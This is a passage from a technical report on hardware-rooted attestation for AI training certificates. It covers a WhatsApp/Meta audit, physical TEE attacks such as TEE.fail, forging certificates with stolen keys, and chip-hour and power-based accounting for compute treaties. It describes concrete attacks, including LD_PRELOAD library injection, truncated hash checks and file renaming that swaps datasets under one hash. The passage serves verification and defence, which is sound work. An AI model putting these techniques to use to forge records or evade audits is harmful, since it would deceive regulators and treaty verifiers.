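The verifier now compares the measurements with reference values. A program's hash has to match exactly, while a firmware version may only have to fall within an approved range. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, calls a report "contested" if its measurements differ from the reference values and "expired" if it is out of date. An expired report needs to be replaced, whereas a contested report is evidence that something other than the approved software or model was present.

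Sokolov tested this with a software imitation of a TPM. The checker accepted a good report, marked one with a changed model hash as contested, and marked a replayed one as expired. It also rejected a false result attached to a genuine report. The test shows that the checks can tell these cases apart, but an imitation TPM provides no hardware security, and the test used a stand-in hash instead of a real model.

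The processor's report alone proves nothing about the GPU. During the audit, Meta's virtual machines turned on the GPU's confidential mode but never checked the GPU's attestation. An insider could have installed a device that imitated an NVIDIA GPU, recorded the data and passed it to a real GPU running without protection. The virtual machines now check the GPU's report against NVIDIA's reference values and shut down if the check fails.

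For a training certificate, the verifier confirms that the data field in the processor's report covers the hash of the GPU's report, and that the GPU was in confidential mode. A script can check the 16,384 GPU reports in the example run. The script should also look for duplicates, because if the same GPU appears under two hosts, one of them may have used the other's report and left its own GPU unchecked. The verifier should not overlook even one failure, since one compromised host can change the whole model.

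The verifier then hashes its own copy of the weights and compares the certificate's dataset and code hashes with the expected values. It has to know exactly what each hash covers. Meta hashed its private folders of model weights and prompts by hashing each file's contents and combining the results in order of filename, but it left the filenames out of the hash. Hess and colleagues show that someone could rename the files without changing the folder's hash, as long as their order stayed the same.

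The same mistake in a training certificate could hide a change of dataset. Suppose a folder contains approved text in *a-train* and other text in *b-unused*. If the developer renames the first file *a-unused* and the second *b-train*, the folder's hash stays the same, but a program that looks for the file whose name ends in "train" now trains on the other text. Meta had not changed its method by the end of the review. It replied that private folders contain no code that could run unmeasured, and that its internal controls make such an attack harder.

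### From a hash back to source code

The last check is whether the measured program does what the developer claims. For that, the verifier needs a reliable way to link the hash to human-readable source code.

In an example from Hess and colleagues, a Meta engineer compiled the virtual machine's bootloader by hand and stored it where other engineers could replace it. The bootloader checks the hashes of the files that load next. Someone could have substituted a version that compared only the first four bytes of each hash instead of all 32. That version would have passed every ordinary test, and Meta would have published its measurement as approved. The attacker could then have tried about four billion variants of a malicious start-up file, an easy job for a computer, until one matched those four bytes. Reading the bootloader's source code would not have revealed the change, because it would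 have been only in the compiled file.

**Reproducible builds** solve this problem most directly. The developer fixes the exact versions of the source, compiler, libraries and build scripts, so anyone who compiles the program gets identical bytes and therefore the same hash. Gloria Z notes that reproducible builds are still unusual because builds often contain small details that depend on the machine. Meta's virtual machine images were not fully reproducible at the end of the audit.

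A **trusted builder** is easier to arrange. An outside service, such as GitHub Actions, compiles the program and signs a statement linking the source to the resulting file, but the verifier has to trust the service. Meta set up automatic builds that record where each file came from. Because Meta runs these builds itself, they help it catch a dishonest employee but offer little protection if the company is dishonest.

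A **transparency log** is a public list of approved software hashes. It makes it harder to use a special version for one customer without leaving a trace, though it does not show what the software does. Meta sends the hash of each new release to the internet company Cloudflare, which logs and signs it, and the WhatsApp app refuses to connect to a server without that signature. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on a second audit of the service, Cloudflare's logs also include hashes of the prompts given to the model.

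The app did not check those signatures carefully enough at first. It accepted entries from test logs that nobody was watching and old entries for software with known flaws. Meta fixed both problems by listing the logs the app may trust and giving entries an expiry date. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours.

A remaining weakness is that Cloudflare's log entries do not depend on one another. Cloudflare and Meta together could rewrite an old entry, and a newcomer would have to compare every entry with someone else's copy to notice the change. If each entry included the hash of the previous one, two people with the same latest hash would know they had the same history. A Merkle tree would make this quicker to check. In October 2026, Meta still described its log as a simple list without such a tree.

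Gloria Z finds the same pattern in the private AI services of Apple, Google, Meta and the startup Tinfoil. The user's software checks the server's attestation, but that check is of little use unless the company also provides a transparency log or a way to audit the source code. A log is useful only if researchers can obtain the software it lists. Meta releases its programs to "eligible researchers", but may wait about 90 days if a release contains a security fix that other companies have not yet announced. Hess and colleagues recommend that an independent reviewer examine such releases in the meantime and publish the conclusion.

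Training code is harder to open to inspection because developers treat it as a trade secret. The obvious compromise is **confidential review**, though it requires everyone else to trust the reviewer. The reviewer signs a non-disclosure agreement, reads the source code, compiles it, and publishes a signed statement that the program with a given hash trains on the data it hashes.

Meta's plan for its model weights and prompts came close to this. Meta would log their hashes publicly and show the files only to outside reviewers under a non-disclosure agreement. Meta regarded these files as data, but the auditors found that it loaded the weights from pickle files, a Python format that can run code when loaded. Someone could have hidden malicious code among the billions of numbers, where reviewers would have struggled to find it. Meta has since switched to software that does not load pickle files.

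A developer could reduce the amount of secret code by publishing the part that hashes the data, calls the training code and signs the result. But someone would still have to review the secret part, because it would determine whether the weights came from the data. Gloria Z leaves open whether companies can keep such code private without making audits unreliable.

### What the measurement leaves out

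The WhatsApp audit found several cases in which an insider could change what the software did without changing its measurement.

The most serious flaw involved environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads when it starts. The virtual machine read some of these from a disk supplied by Meta's host machine, after the hardware had taken its measurements. One variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load a chosen library before any other. An insider could have put a malicious library on the disk, disguised as an ordinary data file, and used LD_PRELOAD to run it with full privileges without changing the attestation report. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 characters and no unusual symbols.

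In a training run, such a library could replace the function that reads records from disk. It could pass the approved records to the code that computes the hash and different ones to the code that trains the model. The certificate would then contain the hash of the approved records, which were not used to train the model.

The second case involved ACPI tables, which describe the computer's hardware to the operating system and can contain small programs. The host supplied these tables, and the measurement did not cover them. The auditors added a fake device whose start-up routine wrote a value of their choice into the virtual machine's memory. Meta fixed this with a new bootloader that checks the tables against an expected hash, which is now part of the measurement.

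A measured program can also contain a safeguard that doesn't work. Meta's virtual machine checked that its model files and prompts were in the transparency log. When auditors from Trail of Bits changed a file, the check failed and printed an error, but the main service started anyway. Someone reading the code might have seen the check and assumed it worked. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) concludes that Meta would have found many of the problems if it had tested the system with deliberately bad inputs.

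Software that loads later needs its own measurement. Meta now keeps its applications separate from the virtual machine's base image so it can update them separately. A program in the base image checks each application against the log and adds the application's hash to the attestation report. When Meta proposed this design, Hess and colleagues warned that an application that broke out of its container could make the base image report false hashes. They therefore advised checking the log before loading an application, so that a malicious one would at least leave a public record.

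A reviewer can find such gaps by listing everything the training program reads and identifying the hash that covers each item. The list should include command-line options, environment variables, libraries loaded during the run, the tokenizer, checkpoints and any file that sets the location of the data. Trail of Bits recommends measuring each input or treating it as hostile. Tinfoil takes the first approach. The measurement of its virtual machine covers a configuration file, and a small program that runs first enforces the file's settings.

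By the end of May 2025, Meta had fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four. Of the eight high-severity problems, only the missing link to Meta's own machines and the lack of reproducible builds remained partly open.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator receives a certificate for the example run eight months after the run ended. The cluster used AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The signatures are valid and the dataset hash matches, but the processors ran outdated firmware, and the training program read a configuration file that no hash covers.

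| Check | Result | What it means | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature chain | Valid up to AMD's and NVIDIA's roots | Keys from genuine chips signed the reports | Accept |
| Revocation | No certificate revoked | The makers have not withdrawn these keys | Accept |
| Freshness | A public log recorded the certificate one day after the run | The developer did not create it later | Accept |
| Debugging | Off on every machine | The host could not use debugging to change memory | Accept |
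| Firmware | AMD had already patched a flaw that lets the host alter protected memory | The developer could have changed the program after its measurement | Reject |
| Program measurement | Matches a reproducible build | The approved program started | Accept, if the firmware is sound |
| GPU reports | All 16,384 match their hosts' reports, with no duplicates | Genuine GPUs in confidential mode took part | Accept, if the firmware is sound |
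| Configuration file | Not covered by any hash | It may have changed the data or loaded other code | Ask for more |
| Dataset hash | Matches the published Merkle root | The certificate refers to the expected dataset | Accept, if the program was unaltered |
| Weights hash | Matches the regulator's copy | The certificate refers to this model | Accept |
| Code review | With the default settings, the program trains on the data it hashes | The claim depends on what the configuration file changed | Ask for more |

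The regulator should not accept this certificate as proof of how the developer trained the model. Eight good results do not make up for the firmware flaw, because several of them depend on the firmware. The training program wrote the dataset hash into the certificate, and a developer able to alter that program could have made it write the hash of any dataset.

The configuration file may be harmless. The regulator can learn more from the program's source code than from a developer's copy of the file, since nothing ties that copy to the file that the program read eight months ago. If the program takes only an address for error messages from the file and rejects everything else, the regulator can disregard the file. If the file can set the location of the data or load a library, the certificate fails on this point too.

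The developer cannot patch the firmware retroactively. It could repeat the run on updated machines, which would take another 4.4 million chip-hours, or the regulator could have parts of the run recomputed from saved checkpoints. The rejected certificate would still be useful for the recomputation, because the logged hashes prevent the developer from substituting a different dataset or model.

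## How far the hardware behind a certificate can be trusted

The regulator in the example could at least see that the firmware was out of date. Other conditions matter just as much, and nothing in a certificate shows whether they hold:

- The chip maker generated its keys properly, and nobody has copied them or used them to certify a false key.
- The manufactured chip matches its design.
- The firmware has no flaw that the prover can exploit.
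- The machine's owner cannot extract a signing key or change protected memory.

The last condition does not hold for Intel's current server processors, and there are good reasons to doubt it for AMD's. Researchers have physically attacked both with cheap equipment, and both companies say their products do not protect against such attacks.

### Why the owner is the hardest attacker to stop

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA designed confidential computing mainly for customers who rent machines, such as a hospital that runs a program in a cloud company's data centre and wants to keep the company's administrators and software away from its records. The designs therefore protect mainly against attacks through software. Locked cages and cameras deter a dishonest technician, as Gloria Z notes, and the cloud company would lose customers if it attacked its own machines.

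The party making the claim in a training certificate often owns the machine, so it controls the operating system and can take a server out of its rack for as long as it likes. It may also gain a great deal from a false record. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip-security research has mostly protected users from outsiders, whereas checks on AI development treat the user as a possible attacker. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes the armed guards and biometric checks that keep strangers away from Google's servers. In a developer's own data centre, the guards work for the developer, which is the party that might tamper with the hardware.

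An attestation report also does not usually show where a machine is. The essay gives the example of starting Google's published firmware on an Intel machine in a basement, which would produce a report that looks exactly like one from Google's cloud. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research at TU Dresden on a similar weakness in live connections, where attacks divert a user's connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented these attacks.

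### Attacks on processors and accelerators

Three attacks in the autumn of 2025 required attaching a small device to a server's memory. WireTap used less than $1,000 of equipment and took under 45 minutes to extract an older Intel server's key, which could sign any SGX report, according to The Hacker News (2025) and the Ritual engineer's essay. KU Leuven reports that Battering RAM used a device costing less than 50 euros and gave the attacker access to memory that SGX was supposed to protect. Intel (2025) acknowledged that WireTap and Battering RAM could expose attestation keys, but treats physical attacks of this kind as out of scope.

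TEE.fail extended the threat to newer memory and current processors. For under $1,000, it extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025). Estimates of how long the attack takes range from three to fifteen minutes. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. This would be a serious obstacle for an intruder, but the machine's owner already controls the kernel.

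TEE.fail forged an Intel report with meaningless measurements, and Intel's checking software still gave it the highest trust rating. A verifier can't rely on public vulnerability lists to learn about such attacks. Sardar (2026) lists recent attacks on TEEs and finds that neither WireTap nor TEE.fail has an entry in CVE, the standard catalogue of security flaws.

Two attacks from September 2026 show that the problem persists. With a small, cheap device that takes minutes to install, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, interfered with confidential virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors and forged reports on Intel's. They coordinated the disclosure with both companies. XCA's *Mior* (2026) demonstrates that someone who controls the software on an AMD host can, without physical access, read and change the memory of its confidential virtual machines or forge valid reports.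 Three earlier attacks from the same project already have CVE entries.

Firmware updates can often block software attacks, so a certificate from a patched machine may still be sound. But the memory attacks exploit the design of the encryption hardware, and the Ritual engineer expects the weakness to last as long as the machines do.

Recent attacks on accelerators have less direct consequences for training certificates. In August 2026, GPUThor gave an attacker full control of a host computer through an NVIDIA workstation card that predates the company's confidential mode, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). *PAGE404* (2026) breaks the isolation between users who share an NVIDIA Grace Hopper GPU, although the paper's reviewers noted that it did not recover a language model's inputs or outputs. Large training runs normally don't involve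 this sharing. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) reports a demonstration by NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium in which compromised surrounding infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it.

The NVIDIA GPU generation after the H100 encrypts GPU memory, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains, but this does not make up for a compromised processor. The TEE.fail researchers used stolen processor keys to pass NVIDIA's confidential-computing checks while running AI work without protection. Because the GPU's report does not cover the dataset or weights, someone who can forge the processor's report can attach a genuine GPU report to it.

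### What one stolen key allows

A developer could forge the certificate for the whole example run by extracting the key from one processor, that of the coordinator that signs for all 2,048 hosts. The developer could start the approved software on every host, collect 2,048 genuine reports, and then sign a cluster report that contains false dataset and weights hashes but passes every check in the previous section.

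The verifier could require each host to sign for its own share of the data, so that the developer would need many more keys to forge the entire record. But at fifteen minutes per machine, extracting all 2,048 keys would take 512 hours, or just over two days with ten technicians working at all times. That is a small effort for a company that can afford 16,384 accelerators, though it would be harder to keep secret than extracting fewer keys.

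The developer can keep signing false certificates until the chip maker revokes the key, and the maker may never discover the theft. A false certificate would contain no sign of the theft, so investigators would have to learn of it from a whistleblower, a physical inspection, or a contradiction with other evidence about the run.

The public log that protects older certificates against newly discovered firmware flaws is less useful against stolen keys, because it shows when a certificate was recorded, but only the thief knows when the key was taken. Once a theft is discovered, a verifier has to doubt everything that chip signed while the developer had access to it. Intel could revoke every processor that TEE.fail affects, but those include its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable chips and the Xeon 6. Replacing the keys would help only briefly, because the owner could extract the new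 ones the same way.

Keeping the signing key in a separate security processor, as in the exclave design, would prevent its theft from ordinary memory. But an owner who can change the training program's memory could still make the program give a genuine chip false hashes to sign. A lasting fix therefore needs both better key storage and memory protection that detects changes.

### Keeping the owner away from the chip

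The easiest remedy is for the developer to train on machines that someone else owns and guards. Faking a certificate would then usually require help from the data centre's staff. Intel has published a format called Platform Ownership Endorsement that lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor gives it a new identity, so old endorsements no longer apply. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls these endorsements the most important near-term development, though Intel had not released the tools when the paper was written. An endorsement is useful only to the extent that the operator is independent of the developer, and it adds nothing when the developer owns the data centre.

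Developers who keep their own machines would need to protect them physically. O'Gara and colleagues reserve the word "tamper-proof" for measures that no relevant attacker can defeat. Tamper-resistant measures stop only some attackers. A tamper-evident seal lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but doesn't prevent it. A tamper-respondent enclosure reacts when someone opens it, for instance by deleting its keys.

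A seal over the memory modules would make the known memory-bus attacks much riskier for an attacker, who has to open the server to carry them out. But if the owner has had time alone with the machine before it is sealed, they may already have extracted the keys. If the server has an Intel processor, inspectors could then watch the owner reset the processor after the seal is on, and accept only reports signed under its new identity.

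Sealed enclosures are harder to use in a data centre than in a payment terminal. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on them concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, while AI chips draw hundreds of watts and need constant cooling. The example cluster also loses about a hundred accelerators to ordinary faults in 11 days, and somebody has to open an enclosure or replace a sealed host each time. A false alarm might erase a host's keys, and if each of the 2,048 hosts had one every ten years, there would be about six during the run.

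The FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) proposals would put more of the checking inside the enclosure. A second chip, the guarantee processor, would sit beside the AI chip and monitor every instruction and data transfer to and from it. It could count operations, hash training data and sign records of both. If someone broke in, the enclosure would wipe its secrets and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

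This would address attacks by the owner far more directly than a commercial TEE does, but it is still only a design. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the design's proposers are confident that some version is feasible, but early versions may have to compromise on security, and strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip. A flaw in the processor would also undermine every record it signs.

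Inspectors could also pick chips or servers at random and examine them for tampering. This works well if cheating requires altering many machines. If the developer has altered 20 of the 2,048 hosts, inspecting 285 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But one altered host is enough to forge a certificate, and inspecting 285 would find it only 14% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it would require inspecting about 1,946. Some laboratory tests destroy the chip, so inspectors couldn't use them on most of a working cluster. Inspectors would also find nothing if the developer had extracted a key, removed the equipment it used and left no marks.

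### Relying less on the chip maker

Even if the hardware were perfectly protected against its owner, the verifier would still depend on the chip maker. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep root key material for every processor they ship, but calls this speculative. If they do, a government might be able to order them to hand it over in secret. A maker can also cheat without such copies, by using its certifying key to approve a signing key for a chip that never existed. A list of chips that inspectors have physically seen would expose an invented chip but not a copied key.

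Open designs let outsiders check part of the hardware. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for a root of trust, and the FlexHEG proposal recommends using one of them in the guarantee processor. Gloria Z notes that open designs of this kind are already used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. She considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance.

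An open design does not show that the factory followed it. Someone could add a back door during design, fabrication or packaging, and it would be in every chip in the production run. Researchers have shown that changing the chemical doping of some transistors can sabotage a circuit without altering its visible layout. O'Gara and colleagues note that the growing complexity of chips makes it harder for attackers to find the right place to tamper and for inspectors to detect the tampering. An auditor could watch the factory, but Gloria Z points out that everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

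**Keys from several parties** would prevent one maker from forging reports alone. A chip might carry keys certified by its maker, its owner's government and an international body, and a verifier would require all three signatures. But if the keys are all in the same chip, an owner who can extract one can probably extract the others. It is more secure to have processors from different makers compute and sign the hashes separately. This requires extra equipment, but the owner would have to break each kind of processor to forge a report.

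**Chip-derived identities** don't require the maker to generate and install a secret key, so the maker has no list of secret keys to lose. Tiny variations in manufacturing make each chip slightly different, and a circuit called a physically unclonable function turns these differences into a key. Someone still has to record which keys belong to genuine chips, and could add a false one. The method also does not protect the key while the chip is using it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a call for more research into whether these circuits are secure and practical enough for identifying AI chips.

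### Which adversaries a certificate can stop

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* grades attackers as commercial actors, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. It expects commercial actors to cheat mostly through software, such as by exploiting weak firmware checks or disguising workloads. That now looks too optimistic for developers who own their machines, because a memory-bus attack costs less than a single accelerator and an AI company has engineers who could carry it out. The company should instead be deterred by the risk that an employee reveals the attack or an investigator finds the equipment.

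The table therefore separates companies that rent their machines from those that own them. It assumes the verifier has carried out all the checks in the previous section.

| Adversary | Likely means | Value of a certificate from current hardware | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company renting from an independent operator | Software flaws; physical attacks only with inside help | Good evidence if the firmware was sound | A signed statement from the operator |
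| Company with its own data centre | The same, plus cheap attacks on memory | Some deterrence, because lying requires deliberate fraud | Seals, surprise inspections and recomputation |
| Well-funded group beyond the law's reach | Power measurements, induced faults and stolen keys | Weak evidence | Tamper-respondent enclosures under outside control |
| State | Chip-editing laboratories, pressure on makers and tampering in the supply chain | Little value on its own | Evidence from equipment that the other side controls |

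How much an adversary fears discovery also matters. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attackers: those who spend little and badly want to avoid being caught, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who don't care about being caught. Seals and inspections can deter the first two. A state about to leave a treaty might belong to the third group, in which case a broken seal would only give the other side some warning.

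Certificates can still be useful against a developer that could forge one. A developer that publishes a false training summary can blame poor records or an ambiguous definition. Extracting a key from the hardware and using it to sign an invented dataset hash would be much harder to explain in court. The certificate also commits the developer to a specific account of the training run, which investigators can compare with its purchase records, power use and saved checkpoints.

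### Trust between rival states

Two states that restrict AI development by treaty would each want to check the other's machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the chips need not be tamper-proof. It points to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines accounts of nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. Tampering with chips should likewise be expensive and leave evidence that inspectors can find later. The paper adds that a state could open and edit a few chips in a specialised laboratory, but could hardly do so with thousands.

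The argument about the number of chips is convincing for devices that limit what each chip can do, because to defeat those limits across a large cluster, a state would have to alter most of its chips. The argument is much weaker for certificates, because a state needs only one signing key to create a false record. Tamper evidence would therefore have to protect every chip whose signature the other side accepts, including spares, from the day its key was created.

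Others think states should stop giving priority to processors that both sides trust. Each side would instead use its own equipment to cross-check the other's, with only simple optical parts that both can inspect. Arms-control researchers have spent about three decades trying to build electronics that rival nuclear powers could both rely on, and have succeeded only with very simple circuits. An AI accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, and no accepted method can prove that none of them is part of a back door.

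Seals and surprise inspections are a reasonable answer if the main danger is an owner opening a server, because a state that wants to stay in the treaty has to avoid being caught even once. But a back door built in at the factory leaves no broken seal to find. Gloria Z considers it probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on chip makers from one country, but the processors and accelerators that now support confidential training come mostly from American companies.

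*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that governance features built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. An agreement that depended on such chips would therefore have to wait five and a half to eight years. Until then, a state could use certificates from commercial chips to decide where to look more closely, but it would be unwise to treat one as proof that a rival had complied.

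The sceptics' approach gives up on accelerators that both sides trust, but it still needs some trusted hardware. Each side has to be confident in its own equipment and make sure that nobody tampers with it inside the other's data centre. Cameras, seals and small, open designs help with that too. The devices to be secured would be much simpler than accelerators.

### How long a signature lasts

A training certificate has to stay convincing for as long as people use the model or argue about its history, which could be many years, while a signature that protects a live connection has to be secure for only a few seconds.

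Current attestation keys use ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. Intel's reports use the 256-bit curve P-256, while AMD's and NVIDIA's use the larger P-384. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break both. Intel's reports are the more immediate concern because Valsorda infers that 256-bit curves may already be unsafe. If they are, an attacker could work out private keys from the public keys in Intel's certificates without touching a chip. These could include the key at the top of Intel's chain, which the attacker could use to approve false keys for any number of nonexistent processors.

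The signature algorithm is difficult to replace in chips already in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the Confidential Computing Consortium's warning that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the hardware needs replacing. Where firmware or other software computes the signature, the maker could issue an update that uses a post-quantum scheme, which is designed to resist quantum computers. But the chip's permanent code may still use the old scheme to check that firmware comes from the maker, so an attacker who can forge the maker's signature could install their own firmware.

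The maker also needs proof that a new signing key belongs to the old chip. The chip could generate a post-quantum key, sign it with its existing key and send it to the maker for certification. This works only until someone else can forge the existing key's signature, because the maker then can't tell whether a request comes from the chip or an impostor. Makers who want to keep older machines useful therefore have to enrol the new keys before then.

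Post-quantum signatures are larger than conventional ones. ML-DSA, one of the standard schemes, produces signatures of 3,309 bytes at its middle security level, compared with 64 bytes for P-256. The extra size makes no practical difference to a training certificate, which may come with 100 megabytes of hardware reports. It matters more for output certificates, since a complete AIR receipt is usually under a kilobyte.

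The pressure to change signature algorithms has grown since late November 2026, but changing them will not protect certificates that have already been issued. A developer can protect an existing certificate by recording its hash in a public log before anyone can forge the original signature. The hash should also cover the chain of certificates, the revocation lists and the reference values that a verifier would need. The developer should keep copies of these files, because chip makers eventually stop supporting old products.

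The log also needs protection, because if it relies on elliptic-curve signatures, someone who breaks the curve could forge an entry with an earlier date. To prevent this, the log's operator can sign the latest Merkle root with a post-quantum scheme and give copies to several independent organisations. Later verifiers can then confirm that the certificate existed by the date in the log, but not that the hardware was trustworthy or that nobody had already stolen its key.

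Verifiers may disagree about how early the log entry has to be. A customer might accept a P-256 certificate logged in March 2026, since few companies could have forged that signature at the time. A rival state has to consider that the other side may have secretly broken the curve before then.

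## Finding the work and the data that certificates leave out

A verifier can get a false picture even if every certificate a developer hands over is genuine, the hardware was sound and nobody has stolen a key, because each certificate describes one computation and does not rule out others. Gloria Z treats completeness as a matter of degree. The verifier wants an upper limit on the computing that the developer's declarations leave out, including work on chips the verifier didn't know about and undeclared work on known chips.

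### How true certificates can mislead

The owner controls the hypervisor, the program that divides a computer among virtual machines. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine, with a different model and no monitoring, beside the one that signs certificates. The isolation that keeps the owner out of the first machine also prevents that machine from detecting the second.

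A chip that never joins a certified run produces no signatures. A developer with 20,000 accelerators could declare 16,384 of them, supply a perfect record for those, and train any models it wanted on the other 3,616.

After a model is certified, its developer can train it further on a machine that doesn't sign certificates. The weights' hash then no longer matches the certificate, but the developer can keep showing that certificate to anyone who doesn't check which model is in use.

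Some training text is written by other models. If one of those models was trained on a prohibited archive, a new model trained on its text can learn much of the archive's content without being trained on any of the archive's documents. The new model's computation total also leaves out the computation used for the first model.

Fine-tuning can start from weights of unknown origin, and so can a run that the developer calls pretraining. Pretraining should start from random numbers, but nobody can tell from a hash alone whether the weights a developer has labelled "initial weights" are random or come from a trained model.

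Better chip security alone would not close these gaps, because the signed statement is true in every case.

### What a negative claim needs

To accept the claim that the example model learned nothing from a certain newspaper's archive, a verifier needs a certified starting point, an unbroken chain of certificates and an account of all the computing available to the developer.

The initial weights are the easiest part to provide. The seed that generates them can be a public random number drawn after the developer has committed to the code, as with the order of the data. Anyone can then generate the same weights and check their hash. Baker and colleagues include such random initial weights among the checks that make a false training record harder to construct.

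The chain must run from those weights to the deployed model, and the verifier must be able to search every dataset used along the way. If the hardware and the reviewed programs are sound, the starting point and the chain together rule out direct training on the archive, because an uncertified update between two steps would keep their hashes from matching.

The account of computing covers what happened outside the chain. For example, the developer might have trained a second model on the archive and used it to write training text for the first. Some negative claims are also about the developer rather than a single model, such as a promise to train nothing above a certain size. The account gives some protection against forged certificates, because a developer who signs a false history with a stolen key still had to train the real model somewhere, and those chip-hours have to appear in the total.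 The account cannot cover text bought from another company, which would have to account for its own models.

### Adding up the chip-hours

The basic sum is simple:

unexplained chip-hours = (number of chips × hours) − certified chip-hours − confirmed idle hours

Even a small remainder can hide a large model. Gloria Z gives the example of a site with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. One percent of the site's capacity is 10¹⁷ operations per second, which would reach 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. That total is the strict threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety organisation. The assumed speed is close to an H100's theoretical peak. If each GPU performed the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second assumed for the example run, reaching the threshold would take about 290 days.

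The example run used 4.4 million chip-hours. If 5% of them were unexplained, the missing work could be

0.05 × 6.3 × 10²⁴ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

That is enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 7.5 trillion tokens, since 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (7.5 × 10¹²) gives the same figure. Five percent of the run is about 13 hours of the whole cluster's time, which genuine downtime could easily explain. The cluster has roughly a hundred hardware failures in 11 days, and if each one stopped all the machines for eight minutes, the lost time would also be about 13 hours. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the chips were idle during those stops.

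The developer might also withhold some certificates. Baker and colleagues suggest recording chip-hours in every certificate, so that the developer can account for its total chip-hours only by handing over all of them. A chip could also count the certificates it issues, using a counter that nobody can turn back. If the count is 41 and the developer supplies 40, one is missing. Under a stricter version, chips would lose some of their functions unless the verifier confirmed receipt of their certificates. All of these methods need system software that certifies every job on the chip. With current hardware, a program gets a report only if it asks for one.

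If the verifier can't trust the recorded chip-hours, it can estimate them from the declared work:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from under 1% to around 90%, and about 50% is common in training. The verifier has to assume a high figure, because otherwise a developer could run its declared work more efficiently than expected and use the time saved for something else. But a high figure penalises honest developers whose work runs less efficiently. If the example's accelerators have the H100's peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, they ran at about 40%. A verifier who assumed 50% would accept only 3.5 million of the 4.4 million chip-hours, and the remaining 19% would look suspicious although nothing was wrong.

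The developer can also overstate the work it declares by claiming the same job twice or listing computations it never ran. Baker and colleagues would look for duplicates and for code whose results are never used, and would re-run samples of the work. They expect padding in the code to be the hardest of these tricks to detect.

### Counting the chips

The sum depends on knowing how many chips there are. A register of who owns each accelerator would supply that number, at least for chips sold after the register began. Cloud companies already have part of this information in their billing records, which list chip types and chip-hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable today. But each company sees only its own customers, so a developer can split its work among several companies, and the records don't cover machines that developers own themselves.

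Electricity use may reveal chips that are missing from the records. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. An electricity company would notice such a load but could not tell from its size whether the customer was running AI.

MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, and a developer could train a model by linking many of them. At the speed of the example run, one cluster alone would need about 19 months to train the 7-billion-parameter model. Parshall (2026) argues in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that small clusters are easier to recognise in one respect, their steady power use. With cooling, each would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, and would run day and night, which few businesses do. Parshall found that only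 0.8% of metered buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts typically had an average load above 90% of their peak, so a cluster with its own meter would stand out.

Electricity companies have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at up to about 4,000 sites, which Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

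Clusters behind the meter of a factory or another large customer are much harder to find. For these, Parshall's method can only narrow down where inspectors should look. In many of the scenarios, inspectors would have to make around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the US workplace-safety agency makes now. The analysis also leaves out clusters with their own generators, which are an obvious choice for anyone trying to avoid the grid.

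### Counters and memory tests

The verifier has to find out whether known chips did anything besides the certified work. The counters already in GPUs are little help because the owner controls the software that reads them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) notes that an operator could invent the readings, or replay those from a permitted job while running a hidden one.

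A counter designed for verification would be better. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for small circuits that deduct each authorised computation from a fixed allowance. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. The paper cites an assessment that no working prototype of such on-chip mechanisms exists.

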